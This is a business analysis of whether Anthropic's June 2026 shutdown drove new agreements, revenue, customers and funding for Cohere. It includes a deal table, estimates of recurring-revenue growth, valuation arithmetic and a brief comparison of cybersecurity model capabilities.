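Suppose a security team at a large software company used Mythos 5 to find flaws in its products. The model has to read a large codebase, pick out code that looks dangerous, write an exploit to confirm each flaw, and propose a repair. Mistakes at any step waste time, so the team wants the strongest model it can get. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that nobody outside Anthropic's chosen circle could test Mythos 5 independently. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, is still a rough guide to its abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits on its own and take over small, poorly defended simulated company networks, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

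Command A+ would have been a poor substitute. Opper's *Command A+* lists its scores as 25% on an older test of programming in a terminal, 1% on a newer version and 0% on a software engineering test. The team would have done better with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were both still available. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but only about 20 companies could use it at first.

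The model may matter less than this suggests. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort's security company, AISLE, builds systems that guide models in finding such flaws, and he concluded that the system matters more than the model inside it. But he had given the models short snippets of code that contained the flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that this is far easier than finding a flaw in a large codebase, and that writing a working exploit may still require a model like Mythos. Fort replied in the comments that AISLE's full system, as opposed to his small experiment, had matched and sometimes beaten Mythos, judging by public evidence from heavily tested software such as OpenSSL.

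Cohere evidently found this persuasive. It announced on 15 October that it would buy AISLE, and on 13 November it reported that it had completed the purchase and would set up a cybersecurity business, with Fort leading its research on AI security. If AISLE's results hold up with Cohere's models, a security team that contacts Cohere now could get a much better offer than it would have in June.

A bank's staff might need to search confidential contracts, loan files and internal rules. Much of that work happens before the language model starts. Embed converts each passage and the employee's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, Rerank puts the most relevant first, and Command writes an answer from them. The model needs little general knowledge because the facts are in the passages. It has to read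 them accurately and indicate when they contain no answer, and Command A+ is unusually good at the latter.

The bank also cares where its documents go, which made Fable 5 a worse fit than its scores suggest. Anthropic's policy was to keep customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it admitted that this had "real costs" with customers. A bank that can't send its loan files to an outside company might never have used Fable 5 for them, but it can run Cohere's whole system on its own servers.

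The bank's case has limits as well. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a test of reasoning across long documents to its index, using 4,592 PDF pages. Opper lists Command A+ at 1% on it. The model can probably find the notice period in a contract for an employee, but it is likely to be close to useless for working out the bank's total exposure from several hundred pages of tables and footnotes.

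### Why many callers may have wanted a backup

Cohere's models were much better suited to being a backup than a replacement, because a backup doesn't have to match the main service, only keep essential work going until it returns. A bank could use Claude for difficult analysis and run Cohere's Command on its own servers for document search, which would then keep running despite any order from Washington.

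Cohere has since built its products for customers who use its models alongside others. Cohere's *North 2* lets customers run the platform with Cohere's models or bring their own. A customer could normally connect North to Claude and switch to Command if Claude became unavailable, keeping the same agents, permissions and spending limits. This would not work on an air-gapped system, which can't reach Claude. The customer would also have to test its agents on both models, since instructions written for one model often work badly on another.

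A business that wants a backup also has to buy or reserve scarce, expensive chips that may sit partly idle, a cost that API customers are not used to. Some callers would have decided that a second API contract, perhaps with Mistral, was enough protection. Others could download Command A+ and run it without paying Cohere, so even a caller who chose Cohere's model might never have become a customer.

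## Which agreements followed, and did the shutdown cause them?

Cohere announced several agreements after the shutdown, but hardly any were with customers. It bought companies, arranged for more computing power and recruited consultancies to sell its products. The only new paid work made public by early December was a job for the Royal Canadian Navy, which came from a partnership Cohere had formed in December 2025, before the shutdown.

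### Agreements since April 2026

The types of agreement differ mainly in who pays. In a customer contract, the other party pays Cohere. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records an intention to work together, usually without requiring anyone to buy anything. In a sales partnership, another company offers Cohere's products to its own clients, so Cohere earns money only if one of them buys. In a computing deal or an acquisition, Cohere normally pays.

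| Other party | First public | Latest known step | Type | Disclosed value | Stated link to the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's innovation department | August 2025 (federal MOU) | Roll-out reported 17 April 2026 | Paid customer contract | C$840,000 before tax | None: signed in March |
| Aleph Alpha | April 2026 | Definitive agreement, 16 September | Merger | About US$20 billion for the combined company | None known |
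| Calian | Late May 2026 | Same | Defence sales partnership | None known | None: signed in May |
| Québec government | 9 June 2026 | Same | MOU | No money involved | None: signed 9 June |
| Humain | July 2026 | Capacity due by late 2027 | Computing supply | None known | None known |
| PwC | 5 October 2026 | Same | Sales partnership | None | None known |
| Royal Canadian Navy, through Thales | December 2025 | Task order announced 6 October 2026 | Paid work, with Thales as the contractor | None | None |
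| HCLTech | 12 October 2026 | Plans announced 17 November | Sales partnership | None | None known |
| AISLE | 15 October 2026 | Completed by 13 November | Acquisition | None known | None known |
| Defence programme in Singapore | 4 November 2026 | Same | Sales programme | None known | None known |
| Partners in Japan | 13 November 2026 | Same | New subsidiary and sales partnerships | None known | None known |
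| cubic | 13 November 2026 | Same | Acquisition | None known | None known |

The table is probably missing some private contracts, since companies seldom publish them. The listed entries don't show that announcements sped up after the shutdown. Four became public in the ten weeks before the shutdown and eight in the 25 weeks after it began, which is a slightly slower rate.

Seven of those eight came in October and November, roughly when agreements would appear if talks had started in June and taken four or five months. But Cohere was also raising money that autumn and announced the first part of its Series E investment on 29 October (Cohere, 2026). A company that wants investors has good reason to show them new partners, so the timing doesn't favour either explanation much.

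### Paid contracts with the Canadian government

Canada's federal government was a paying customer well before June 2026. It signed an MOU with Cohere on 19 August 2025, which the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) announced. The MOU didn't oblige the government to buy anything, and BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reported that it had not yet led to a contract.

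The first public contract came eleven weeks later. Shared Services Canada's *Contract Details* list a one-year licence for C$339,000, starting on 6 November 2025. The department runs the government's computer systems, and Hemmadi (2026) reported that it was buying access to Cohere's main model for an AI assistant intended for all public servants.

Two larger purchases came in March 2026. One was another one-year licence, worth C$1,356,000 according to Shared Services Canada's *Contract Details*, exactly four times the value of the first. The buyer and description are the same, so it may well be a bigger version of the same arrangement.

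The other put North into the federal innovation department. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* that up to 1,400 of the department's roughly 5,900 employees would use the platform to search, summarise and draft documents and to automate tasks. Neither side disclosed the price, but it appears in two public records. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Contract Details* lists C$949,200, while CanadaBuys' *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* lists C$965,790 for the same twelve months. Sales tax explains the difference. Both figures come to C$840,000 after removing Ontario's 13% tax from the lower one and Québec's combined 14.975% from the higher one, so the two records almost certainly describe the same contract.

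If the contract covers all 1,400 users, Ottawa pays C$600 a year for each, or C$50 a month. At that price, giving North to the whole department would bring Cohere about C$3.5 million a year. The two March contracts total C$2.04 million before tax, well under 1% of Cohere's reported recurring income at the end of 2025. Ottawa is still valuable to Cohere as an example to show other governments.

Both contracts end in March 2027. No later federal contract with Cohere has surfaced, although one could exist. The government's much larger commitment of up to C$1.6 billion is an investment in the company, not a purchase from it (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026).

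### The navy's task order

The navy work is the closest thing to a new sale. WebWire's *Thales and Cohere Reach New Milestone*, a press release of 6 October, announced that Thales Canada had received a task order (an instruction to do a specific job) under its existing contract to maintain and support the navy's Arctic patrol vessels and supply ships. Thales and Cohere will use AI agents, overseen by people, to automate some of the administrative and logistics work. The companies describe this as the first use of such agents in the navy's maintenance and support.

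Thales holds the contract, so Cohere presumably gets a share of the payment, but neither company disclosed an amount. The two companies had already been working towards such a job. Naval Today's *Thales links up with tech firm to advance AI solutions* (2025) reported their partnership on 8 December 2025, and its stated purpose, AI agents for naval support, is very close to that of the October order. Thales also said in the original announcement that they would research defence uses together.

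Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, said in the October release that the agents could work in "disconnected environments". A ship at sea can't count on a good internet connection, so the navy had a reason to want software that runs on its own machines even without Anthropic's shutdown.

### The Québec memorandum

Cohere announced its MOU with Québec's Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. The MOU was Cohere's first with a provincial government and provides for workshops and discussions about how the public service might use AI. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* that the MOU had no financial implications and was not a contract.

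Québec had its own reasons for wanting a Canadian supplier. The province had recently published a plan on digital sovereignty, and the minister, France-Élaine Duranceau, said the partnership fitted its "vision of digital sovereignty". The government also faced criticism for cost overruns on four healthcare software contracts, some of which involved American firms. McLauchlan suggested that the province might be using the MOU to work out what it needed before starting a formal purchase.

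Québec signed the MOU three days before the June order. If it had signed a week later, most people would have taken the MOU as a response to the shutdown, since it involved a government, a Canadian supplier and talk of sovereignty. This makes it a useful check on the other agreements, because it shows that agreements that look like reactions to the shutdown were already happening without it.

### Partners who might bring customers

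On 5 October, the accounting and consulting firm PwC announced a global alliance with Cohere that starts in Canada. PwC provides consultants, and Cohere provides the models and North. Stan noted that the companies named no client and gave no contract value or timetable. PwC's consultants could introduce Cohere to many large businesses, but each business would still have to decide to buy.

The partnership with HCLTech, an Indian IT services company, is more specific. HCLTech became one of Cohere's preferred "systems integrators" (firms that install software and connect it to a customer's existing systems) for Canada and Germany. The two companies plan to start with insurance, financial services and manufacturing. EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany* lists possible uses such as checking insurance claims against rules that differ between jurisdictions,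 or helping staff find technical documents. Cohere's models are best suited to document tasks like these. But the companies disclosed no prospective customers, prices or launch dates.

HCLTech had mentioned the signed partnership in its earnings call on 12 October, more than a month before the public announcement. The choice of Canada and Germany suggests a cause other than the shutdown. Cohere will have its two headquarters there after merging with Aleph Alpha, and the combined company will need local firms to install its products in both countries.

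Cohere's defence partnerships also began before June. In January it signed an agreement with TKMS, a German shipbuilder competing to supply Canada's new submarines, to explore how AI could help with crew decisions, training and managing information on board (ASDNews, *TKMS and Cohere Sign Teaming Agreement*, 2026). In late May it agreed with Calian, a Canadian defence contractor, to "evaluate and integrate" AI for the Canadian military and its allies (MilitaryLeak, *Calian and Cohere Partner to Bring Sovereign AI to Defence Industry*, 2026). Hemmadi's April article also lists Hanwha and Saab as partners. These companies could bring Cohere substantial work, but only if they win military contracts, and large defence projects take years.

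In November Cohere expanded its sales efforts in Asia. On 4 November Cohere (2026) announced a "defence AI accelerator" in Singapore, a programme to help public bodies move AI projects from trials to everyday use. Nine days later it announced a Japanese subsidiary and partnerships with local businesses, in a release that Thailand Business News carried as *Cohere Deepens Commitment to Japan with Sovereign AI Investments* (2026). The headline also included the phrase "Growing Enterprise Adoption". Opening an office isn't a sale, but it suggests that Cohere expects demand in Japan. It deserves a bit more weight than an executive's remark on television because it costs money.

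### Computing power from Humain

In July Cohere announced a collaboration with Humain, a Saudi AI company that is building data centres. Humain will provide dedicated computing infrastructure for Cohere's next generation of models, and the two companies will jointly develop AI for businesses and specialised sovereign models. Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East* reports that the new capacity should be running by the last quarter of 2027.

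Humain is the supplier, so most of the money probably goes from Cohere to Humain. The joint development work could lead to sales in the Middle East, where the Saudi telecoms company STC Group was already a large Cohere client.

The talks behind the July announcement probably started before the June shutdown. The announcement credited diplomatic and economic ties between Canada and Saudi Arabia, and infrastructure deals that depend on relations between governments are seldom arranged in a few weeks. A company flooded with enquiries might well seek more computing power, but this capacity will arrive more than a year after the June enquiries, too late to help any of those callers quickly.

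### The merger and the acquisitions

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced plans to merge in April, two months before the shutdown, and signed the definitive agreement on 16 September. Stan put the value of the combined company at about $20 billion. In its September announcement, Cohere said the merged company would have more than 1,000 employees and keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, would become chief operating officer.

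It is a little unclear whether the merger has closed. In September it still needed final regulatory approvals, and Stan reported on 5 October that it had not closed. On 13 November Cohere included Aleph Alpha in a list of four transactions it had "completed" during the year. The closing date matters for counting customers because Aleph Alpha has long-standing relationships with German public bodies. Once the companies combine, Cohere can add those customers to its total even if none of its callers became customers.

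The shutdown might have helped the merger in a smaller way, by making German officials keener on a transatlantic alternative after they saw the US government cut off a supplier. This is speculation, and five months from plan to signed agreement isn't unusually fast.

Cohere's purchase of the security company AISLE came after the shutdown. In the October announcement, Cohere argued that security had become one of the main factors in whether organisations succeed in adopting AI. AISLE co-founder Ondrej Vlcek will run the new cybersecurity business, and Cohere plans to make Prague its centre for the work.

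The AISLE purchase has perhaps the most plausible connection to the shutdown of any agreement, since security teams complained most loudly about losing Mythos 5. However, Mythos's capabilities had alarmed the security industry before June, so a company that wanted to sell protection against AI-assisted hacking had a reason to buy AISLE with or without the shutdown.

Cohere also hired the team behind cubic, which makes an AI code review tool, and earlier in the year it bought Reliant AI, which works in healthcare and drug development. These deals give Cohere more to sell, but they aren't evidence about who is buying its products.

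### Did the shutdown cause any of them?

An agreement caused by the shutdown should have begun after 12 June. The case for a causal link would be stronger if one of the parties cited the shutdown as a reason, and if the customer had been using Anthropic's models. None of the agreements in the table is known to meet all three conditions.

The shutdown can't have caused the federal contracts, the Calian partnership or the Québec MOU, which were all signed before the order. The Aleph Alpha merger was already planned and the navy's task order continued an older partnership, so the shutdown can't have started either, though it could have made them bigger or faster. That leaves Humain, PwC, HCLTech, AISLE, cubic and the expansion in Asia as deals the shutdown could have caused. These were first announced after June, but the talks may have begun earlier.

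No party is known to have publicly linked its agreement to the shutdown. Neither Thales nor Cohere mentions Anthropic in the navy release. This silence is stronger evidence against a link than it would usually be, because Cohere's executives had talked about the shutdown in June on television, at a trade fair and in a newspaper column. If a bank or a ministry had signed up because of it, Cohere would have had good reason to ask for permission to say so. The other parties may have had reasons not to mention it. A consultancy has little to gain by reminding clients of a rival product's troubles, and a firm with American customers may not want to criticise Washington.

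In November, Cohere also gave a broader explanation for demand, writing that "over the past year" organisations had changed how they approach AI and now wanted systems under their own control. That puts the start of the change around late 2025, when Ottawa was buying its first licence.

The hardest condition to check is whether the customers had used Anthropic. The innovation department's staff had other tools, and Hemmadi mentions that many federal employees could use Microsoft Copilot and the government's own assistant. There is no public sign that the navy or the Québec ministry relied on Claude. The condition doesn't apply to acquisitions and computing deals, because the other party isn't a customer.

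The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lost access to Mythos. The centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, and Hemmadi reports that Cohere had previously held a contract with that agency. So the agency had a reason to contact Cohere in June and already knew the company. If the shutdown led to a government contract, the agency would be a sensible place to look for it, though it might not publish the contract.

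On this evidence, the shutdown probably caused few, if any, of the agreements Cohere has announced, but it may have made some easier to negotiate. A PwC partner proposing a Canadian AI supplier would have had a much stronger argument in July than in May, and the companies would not need to mention the shutdown in a press release.

### How long buyers take

The lack of new contracts might only mean that it is too soon. Before buying software like North, a large organisation usually asks for a demonstration, tries the product with a few staff, checks its security and data handling, finds the money and negotiates terms. A private deployment also requires obtaining and setting up servers.

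The innovation department's purchase of North is a well-documented example. Hemmadi reports that the department's in-house AI team hosted a workshop in May 2025 where Cohere demonstrated North, and its IT unit then tested the platform. The federal MOU followed in August, and the department signed its contract in March 2026, about ten months after the workshop. This purchase was fairly easy because the department already used a Cohere model to summarise parliamentary committee meetings, and it bought North without competing bids on the grounds that only Cohere could supply it. A competitive tender would normally take longer.

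Other deals took a similar amount of time. Shared Services Canada signed its first licence eleven weeks after the MOU, though officials must have been talking to Cohere before that. Thales and Cohere took ten months to go from their partnership to the navy's order, even with an existing contract that they could use. Private companies can move faster once they have decided. Bell, for example, went from partnership to roll-out in nine weeks, not counting the time the two companies had spent negotiating.

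If a serious buyer takes between eleven weeks and ten months to sign, one who first called on 15 June 2026 would sign between early September 2026 and mid-April 2027. If 100 such buyers signed at an even rate over that period, about 42 would have signed by 5 December. The even rate is only an assumption, and budget timing could lower the number. Ottawa signed both of its larger contracts with Cohere in March, when its financial year ends, so a department that called in June might wait until the following spring.

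Contracts also take time to become public. Canadian departments report theirs by quarter, and The Logic's story about the November 2025 licence appeared three months after the start date. A federal contract signed in October or November 2026 might not show up until early 2027. If all 100 callers were federal departments, only the 12 or so that had signed by the end of September would be likely to appear in the records by now. Germany and Britain keep separate procurement records, and private buyers can choose never to announce theirs.

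The missing contracts are not strong evidence that the callers lost interest, but they are some evidence against several hundred organisations having been ready to buy in June. If that many had been ready, dozens should have signed by December, and Cohere would probably have persuaded at least one or two to appear in an announcement.

The same delays make it risky to credit the shutdown for any sales Cohere made in the autumn. A buyer who signed in October after ten months of talks would have first contacted Cohere in December 2025, when nobody outside Anthropic had heard of Fable 5.

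## Did Cohere's revenue, customer numbers and funding grow faster after June?

Cohere's annual recurring revenue (ARR) includes unannounced contracts, so it should be a better guide than press releases to whether the June enquiries led to sales. ARR rose more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026 and the customer count rose twentyfold to 300, according to Cohere's own figures, reported by Dina in *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026). But more than eight months of that year came before the shutdown, and growth in 2026 was almost certainly slower in percentage terms than in 2025. Amounts below are in US dollars unless marked C$.

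### Recurring income before the shutdown

Cohere's ARR was about $62 million at the end of 2024, $100 million in May 2025, $150 million in October 2025 and $240 million at the end of 2025. The 2024 figure comes from Sacra, and the October figure is an estimate from Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR*. Reuters reported the May figure as annualised revenue, a looser measure that can include one-off work. The $240 million comes from a memo to investors that CNBC obtained in February 2026, and Cohere declined to comment on it, according to BetaKit. A company can get into legal trouble for giving investors false numbers, so the memo is probably the most reliable of the four sources.

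The memo also put growth at more than 50% a quarter throughout 2025, which doesn't fit the other figures. Four quarters of 50% growth would have taken ARR from $62 million to about $314 million. Reaching $240 million required only about 40% a quarter. BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North* cites a report that Cohere's $200 million target for 2025 was nearly three times its level at the start of the year. That implies a starting level of roughly $70 million, from which reaching $240 million would have taken growth of about 36% a quarter.

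The word "sales" may explain the gap. Hemmadi (2026) writes in *Cohere tells investors its revenues have hit US$240M rate* that "sales" grew by more than 50% a quarter. If the memo used the word to mean new contracts, or the revenue earned in each quarter, these could have grown faster than ARR. Either way, 40% is the fairer figure to compare with 2026.

### What 165% growth comes to in dollars

Growth of 165% means that ARR became 2.65 times as large. Sacra repeats the percentage but gives no dollar amount for 2026, so an estimate has to start from ARR at the end of September 2025. The nearest published figure is Sacra's $150 million for October, which multiplied by 2.65 gives about $398 million.

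ARR would then have gone from $240 million to $398 million in the first three quarters of 2026, or 1.66 times as much. That is an average of about 18% a quarter, because 1.183 × 1.183 × 1.183 is 1.66. The result depends on the starting figure:

| ARR at end of September 2025 | When this would be right | Implied ARR at end of September 2026 | Average growth per quarter in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | Sacra's October estimate was too high | $318 million | 10% |
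| $150 million | Sacra's estimate was about right | $398 million | 18% |
| $160 million | ARR grew 50% in the last quarter of 2025 | $424 million | 21% |
| $171 million | ARR grew 40% in that quarter | $454 million | 24% |

Cohere said its ARR grew "more than" 165% in the year to September 2026, so the true quarterly growth rates could be a little higher than these results, but none of them is near 40%. If ARR had kept growing at 40% a quarter, it would have reached about $659 million by September 2026. Annual growth of 165% would then imply ARR of $249 million in September 2025, which is more than Cohere had three months later. The slowdown is therefore a fairly safe conclusion even if Sacra's estimate is wrong.

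Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so the slowdown isn't necessarily bad news for Cohere. In dollars, it added about $178 million of ARR in 2025, or $45 million a quarter. With the $150 million starting figure, it added about $53 million a quarter in 2026, slightly more than the 2025 average but well below the $90 million it apparently added in the last quarter of 2025. With the $120 million starting figure, the 2026 average is $26 million.

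### Why the yearly figure can't show what happened after June

A growth rate for a whole year gives only the start and the end. ARR could have taken many routes between them, and the shutdown's effect depends on the route. These three all start from $240 million in December 2025 and end at $398 million in September 2026:

| Possible route | End of March | End of June | End of September | Growth from July to September |
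|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | $284 million | $336 million | $398 million | 18% |
| Slow start, then a surge after the shutdown | $264 million | $290 million | $398 million | 37% |
| Fast start, then a slowdown after the shutdown | $300 million | $375 million | $398 million | 6% |

Cohere could truthfully have reported 165% growth in any of the three cases. Its ARR at the end of June 2026 would be enough to tell which one occurred. The company must have that figure, since it calculates ARR at the end of September and told investors about quarterly growth in 2025.

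September was also too early to expect much growth from the shutdown. If serious buyers take eleven weeks to ten months to sign, as Cohere's earlier deals suggest, only about 12% of those who called in mid-June would have signed by 30 September. ARR at the end of December would be a better test, although Cohere may include contracts that came with Aleph Alpha and the other companies it bought, which would raise the total without any new sales.

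Other factors also raised Cohere's income in the same period. North went on general sale in 2025, and Cohere charges for it per user, so ARR rises when an existing customer, such as a bank, extends it from one department to the whole company. Sacra attributes the growth up to September 2026 to new customers and to expansions after North's launch. According to 杨 (2026), in *Cohere正在推进一轮大规模融资，估值超200亿美元*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, Cohere's chief financial officer, François Chadwick, said when the company announced its new funding that it had attracted more customers by stressing security and efficiency, at a time when they faced rising computing costs and AI-driven hacking. He does not mention the shutdown in the remarks reported there.

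Foreign demand had also been growing since 2025. Sacra estimated that by October 2025 the American share of Cohere's revenue had fallen from about 85% to about 55% in less than a year, which implies about $68 million of recurring revenue from other countries.

### What counts as a customer

If Cohere has 300 customers and the number grew twentyfold in a year, it had about 15 in the autumn of 2025. That is strangely few for a company with about $150 million in annual recurring revenue and an API open to outside developers. In its 2025 funding announcement, Cohere named eight large organisations it worked with, including Oracle, Dell, SAP and Royal Bank of Canada, and those eight would have been more than half of its customers.

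"Customer" therefore probably means something narrower than anyone who pays Cohere. Sacra and 智东西's Chinese report on the funding, *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), both repeat the count without defining the word. Cohere might be counting only organisations that use North, private deployments, or contracts above a certain size. North seems the most likely, because a product that had just gone on sale could easily have had 15 customers in its first autumn and 300 a year later. In that case, the twentyfold rise would mostly reflect North's first year on sale.

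The customer count may also include companies that are not simply buyers, which would make it harder to interpret. Cohere's published examples include PwC, which has agreed to sell Cohere's products, and the shipbuilder TKMS, which agreed in January to explore possible uses of AI. Both could also be paying for Cohere's software.

Customer numbers grew about seven times as fast as ARR. Taken at face value, these figures imply that average annual spending per customer fell from $10 million to about $1.3 million. If the original 15 customers still pay a total of $150 million a year, the 285 newer ones pay roughly $870,000 each. If the original 15 have doubled their spending, the newer ones pay only about $340,000 each. These averages are rough, and they would be wrong if Cohere leaves API users out of its customer count but includes their payments in ARR.

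They still give an idea of how large a June effect could be. If 100 of the June callers were serious and 12 had signed by the end of September at $870,000 a year each, they would have added about $10 million to ARR, less than 3% of the total. Nobody could spot that in a yearly growth rate, but it would still be a decent result for Cohere from a single weekend of calls.

Most of Cohere's 285 customers could have signed up after the shutdown even if it had no effect on demand, so a large number of recent customers does not show that the shutdown brought them. If Cohere had gained the same number of customers every week, about 86 of the 285 would have signed up between 12 June and 30 September. If its customer count had grown by the same percentage every week, which is more typical of a new product, about 180 would have.

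Cohere announced almost no new customer contracts between June and December, but this is weak evidence that few of the enquiries led to sales. If the company gained anything like 285 customers in a year and publicly named only a handful, it does not announce most of its sales.

### The October funding round

Cohere announced the first close of its Series E funding round on 29 October, meaning that the first group of investors had signed but others could still join. Cohere aims to raise up to C$7 billion, which it calls the largest private financing ever raised by a Canadian technology company. 智东西 reports that Cohere's three previous large rounds raised about C$380 million in 2023, C$700 million in 2024 and C$840 million in 2025. The new target is more than three and a half times their combined total.

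Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is leading the round and had already committed $600 million. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* lists the other investors as Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital, Inovia Capital, Nvidia, Prosperity7 Ventures and the Canadian government. Its headline is premature, because C$7 billion is a target. Dina reports that Cohere declined to say how much investors had committed, though Chadwick told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

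In the headline of its announcement, Cohere said it was raising the money to meet "surging global demand for secure, sovereign AI". Demand is probably only part of the reason. Gomez said in October 2025 that he hoped to make Cohere profitable by 2029, according to BetaKit, so the company expected to need outside money for years. The full round would also be about twelve times Cohere's September ARR, which is more than it should need to serve 300 customers. Most of the money will more likely go to training larger models, which Pineau had said in June she hoped investors would pay for.

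The two reported valuations of Cohere, $20.5 billion and C$35.7 billion, are consistent. The first is pre-money, meaning the value the investors agreed on before their money went in, and the second is post-money, which includes it. The C$7 billion target is about $5 billion, which implies an exchange rate of C$1.40 to the dollar. Adding $5 billion to $20.5 billion gives $25.5 billion, or C$35.7 billion. The new investors would together own just under 20% of the company.

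The higher figure assumes that Cohere raises the full amount. If it raised only $4 billion, its post-money valuation would be $24.5 billion (C$34.3 billion), at the same share price.

### Canada's stake

Canada agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion, nearly a quarter of the target. At the announced price that would buy about 4.5% of Cohere. The government will pay in stages, with regular reports on whether the company is keeping its commitments. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's office, Cohere must:

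- create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters
- invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates
- continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

MobileSyrup's *Cohere pledges to invest $4 billion into R&D, create 1,500 jobs* (2026) gives larger figures than the government does. Both accounts can be right, since the government's figures are minimums and its job figure covers only technical jobs. Even by the government's figures, Cohere has promised to spend slightly more on Canadian computing than Canada will invest.

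The Canadian government calls this a commercial investment, and it will make money if Cohere's shares rise, but the conditions are those of an industrial policy. An ordinary investor has little reason to care where a company hires its engineers, and might prefer cheaper computing abroad. The investment is therefore good evidence that the government wants a domestic AI company, but weaker evidence that Cohere's customer numbers are growing quickly.

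The shutdown more plausibly influenced Ottawa's investment in Cohere than most of the company's other deals. On 29 October Carney complained that "a very small number of companies, in a very small number of countries" held the most powerful systems, much as he had argued in June. But his plan for an alliance of middle powers predated the shutdown, and he announced the investment while welcoming European Union leaders to a summit in Montréal, as Karadeglija reported in *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026). The shutdown may well have made the investment easier to defend, but Carney might have made it anyway.

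### The price before and after the shutdown

智东西 calculates that Cohere's valuation grew 3.6 times in a year, from C$9.8 billion to C$35.7 billion. That overstates the rise, because the second figure includes up to C$7 billion that the new investors are putting in. A fairer comparison is between the $7 billion at which Sacra valued the company in September 2025 and the $20.5 billion pre-money figure, which is 2.9 times as much. (An earlier stage of the 2025 funding had valued it at $6.8 billion, according to Techzine's *Cohere now worth $6.8B*.)

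Cohere's ARR grew by a factor of 2.65 over roughly the same year, so most of the increase in its valuation reflects a larger business. Investors valued the company at about 47 times ARR in 2025 and about 52 times in October 2026. The small increase in this ratio may come from the merger. Reports don't make clear whether the $20.5 billion valuation includes Aleph Alpha, whose shareholders would own about 10% of the combined company. If it does, Cohere's own part is worth about $18.5 billion, and its valuation grew at almost the same rate as its ARR.

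Most of the rise in valuation also seems to have come before the shutdown. When Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their merger plan in April, the combined company's reported value was about $20 billion. On that figure, $13 billion of the $13.5 billion increase since September 2025 had happened by then, two months before the shutdown. The valuation rose only 2.5% between April and October. If ARR grew steadily through 2026, it rose about 40% between the end of March and the end of September, so investors were paying less per dollar of ARR after the shutdown than before.

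It is uncertain how the companies arrived at the April value of about $20 billion, which Stan repeated in October. In a share-exchange merger, the two companies mainly have to agree on their relative worth, so they can put a generous value on the combined company without anyone paying it in cash. In October, investors were committing billions at that price. Something may have made them more willing to do so between April and October, and the shutdown is one possible cause.

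The shutdown's effect, if any, is more likely to show in the size of the round than in the price. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) cites a September report in the *Globe and Mail* that Cohere was in talks to raise $2 billion to $3 billion at a valuation of $20 billion. By the end of October the target was up to $5 billion. Investors had apparently become keener, or Cohere more ambitious, within a few weeks, but the shutdown can't easily explain this change because it came three months after Fable 5 returned.

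The shutdown may also have stopped the price from falling. *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) described growing fragility among smaller AI deals in September. Cohere raised a record sum in that market at a slightly higher price than in April, though its growth in ARR would be enough to explain the result.

### Plans for a stock market listing

In October 2025, Gomez said that Cohere might go public "soon". *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (Rieger, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Gomez told the *Wall Street Journal* the timing was still uncertain. The newspaper's headline mentioned "surging revenue", so weak sales were apparently not the reason for waiting.

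Anthropic listed that month and was worth nearly $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day, about 50 times Cohere's post-money valuation. Gomez congratulated it and wrote that a successful listing was "good for everyone". But technology shares fell sharply the next day, and Rieger thought Cohere was probably in no hurry to list, given the sell-off and the government's money.

As a private company, Cohere can choose which figures to release, and so far it has released yearly growth. If it listed on a stock exchange, it would have to publish audited accounts and would probably report its revenue for each quarter of 2026 and define "customer". This would show more about its growth after June than any funding announcement.

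## Did Anthropic lose market share, and who gained?

There is no sign that Anthropic lost market share after the shutdown, as it should have if many customers had left. A larger share of American businesses paid Anthropic in July than in May, and its revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second. But the available data makes it hard to detect small shifts or shifts outside the United States, which are the ones most likely to have helped Cohere.

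### Three kinds of market share

A supplier's market share can mean the percentage of businesses that pay it, its share of their spending, or its share of their usage. Analysts usually measure usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose a firm spends $900 a month with Anthropic and $100 with Cohere, but sends half its tokens to each because Cohere's model is cheaper. The firm counts as one paying customer for each company, but Anthropic gets 90% of its spending and half of its usage.

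Anthropic's change in market share depends on whether it is measured by customers, spending or usage. A worried customer could have moved most of its work elsewhere in June but kept a single Claude subscription, in which case Anthropic would have lost spending and usage but no customer. AI agents widen the gap between customer counts and usage, because a few firms with busy agents can use more tokens than thousands of firms whose staff only ask questions. Agents generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual study of business spending on AI.

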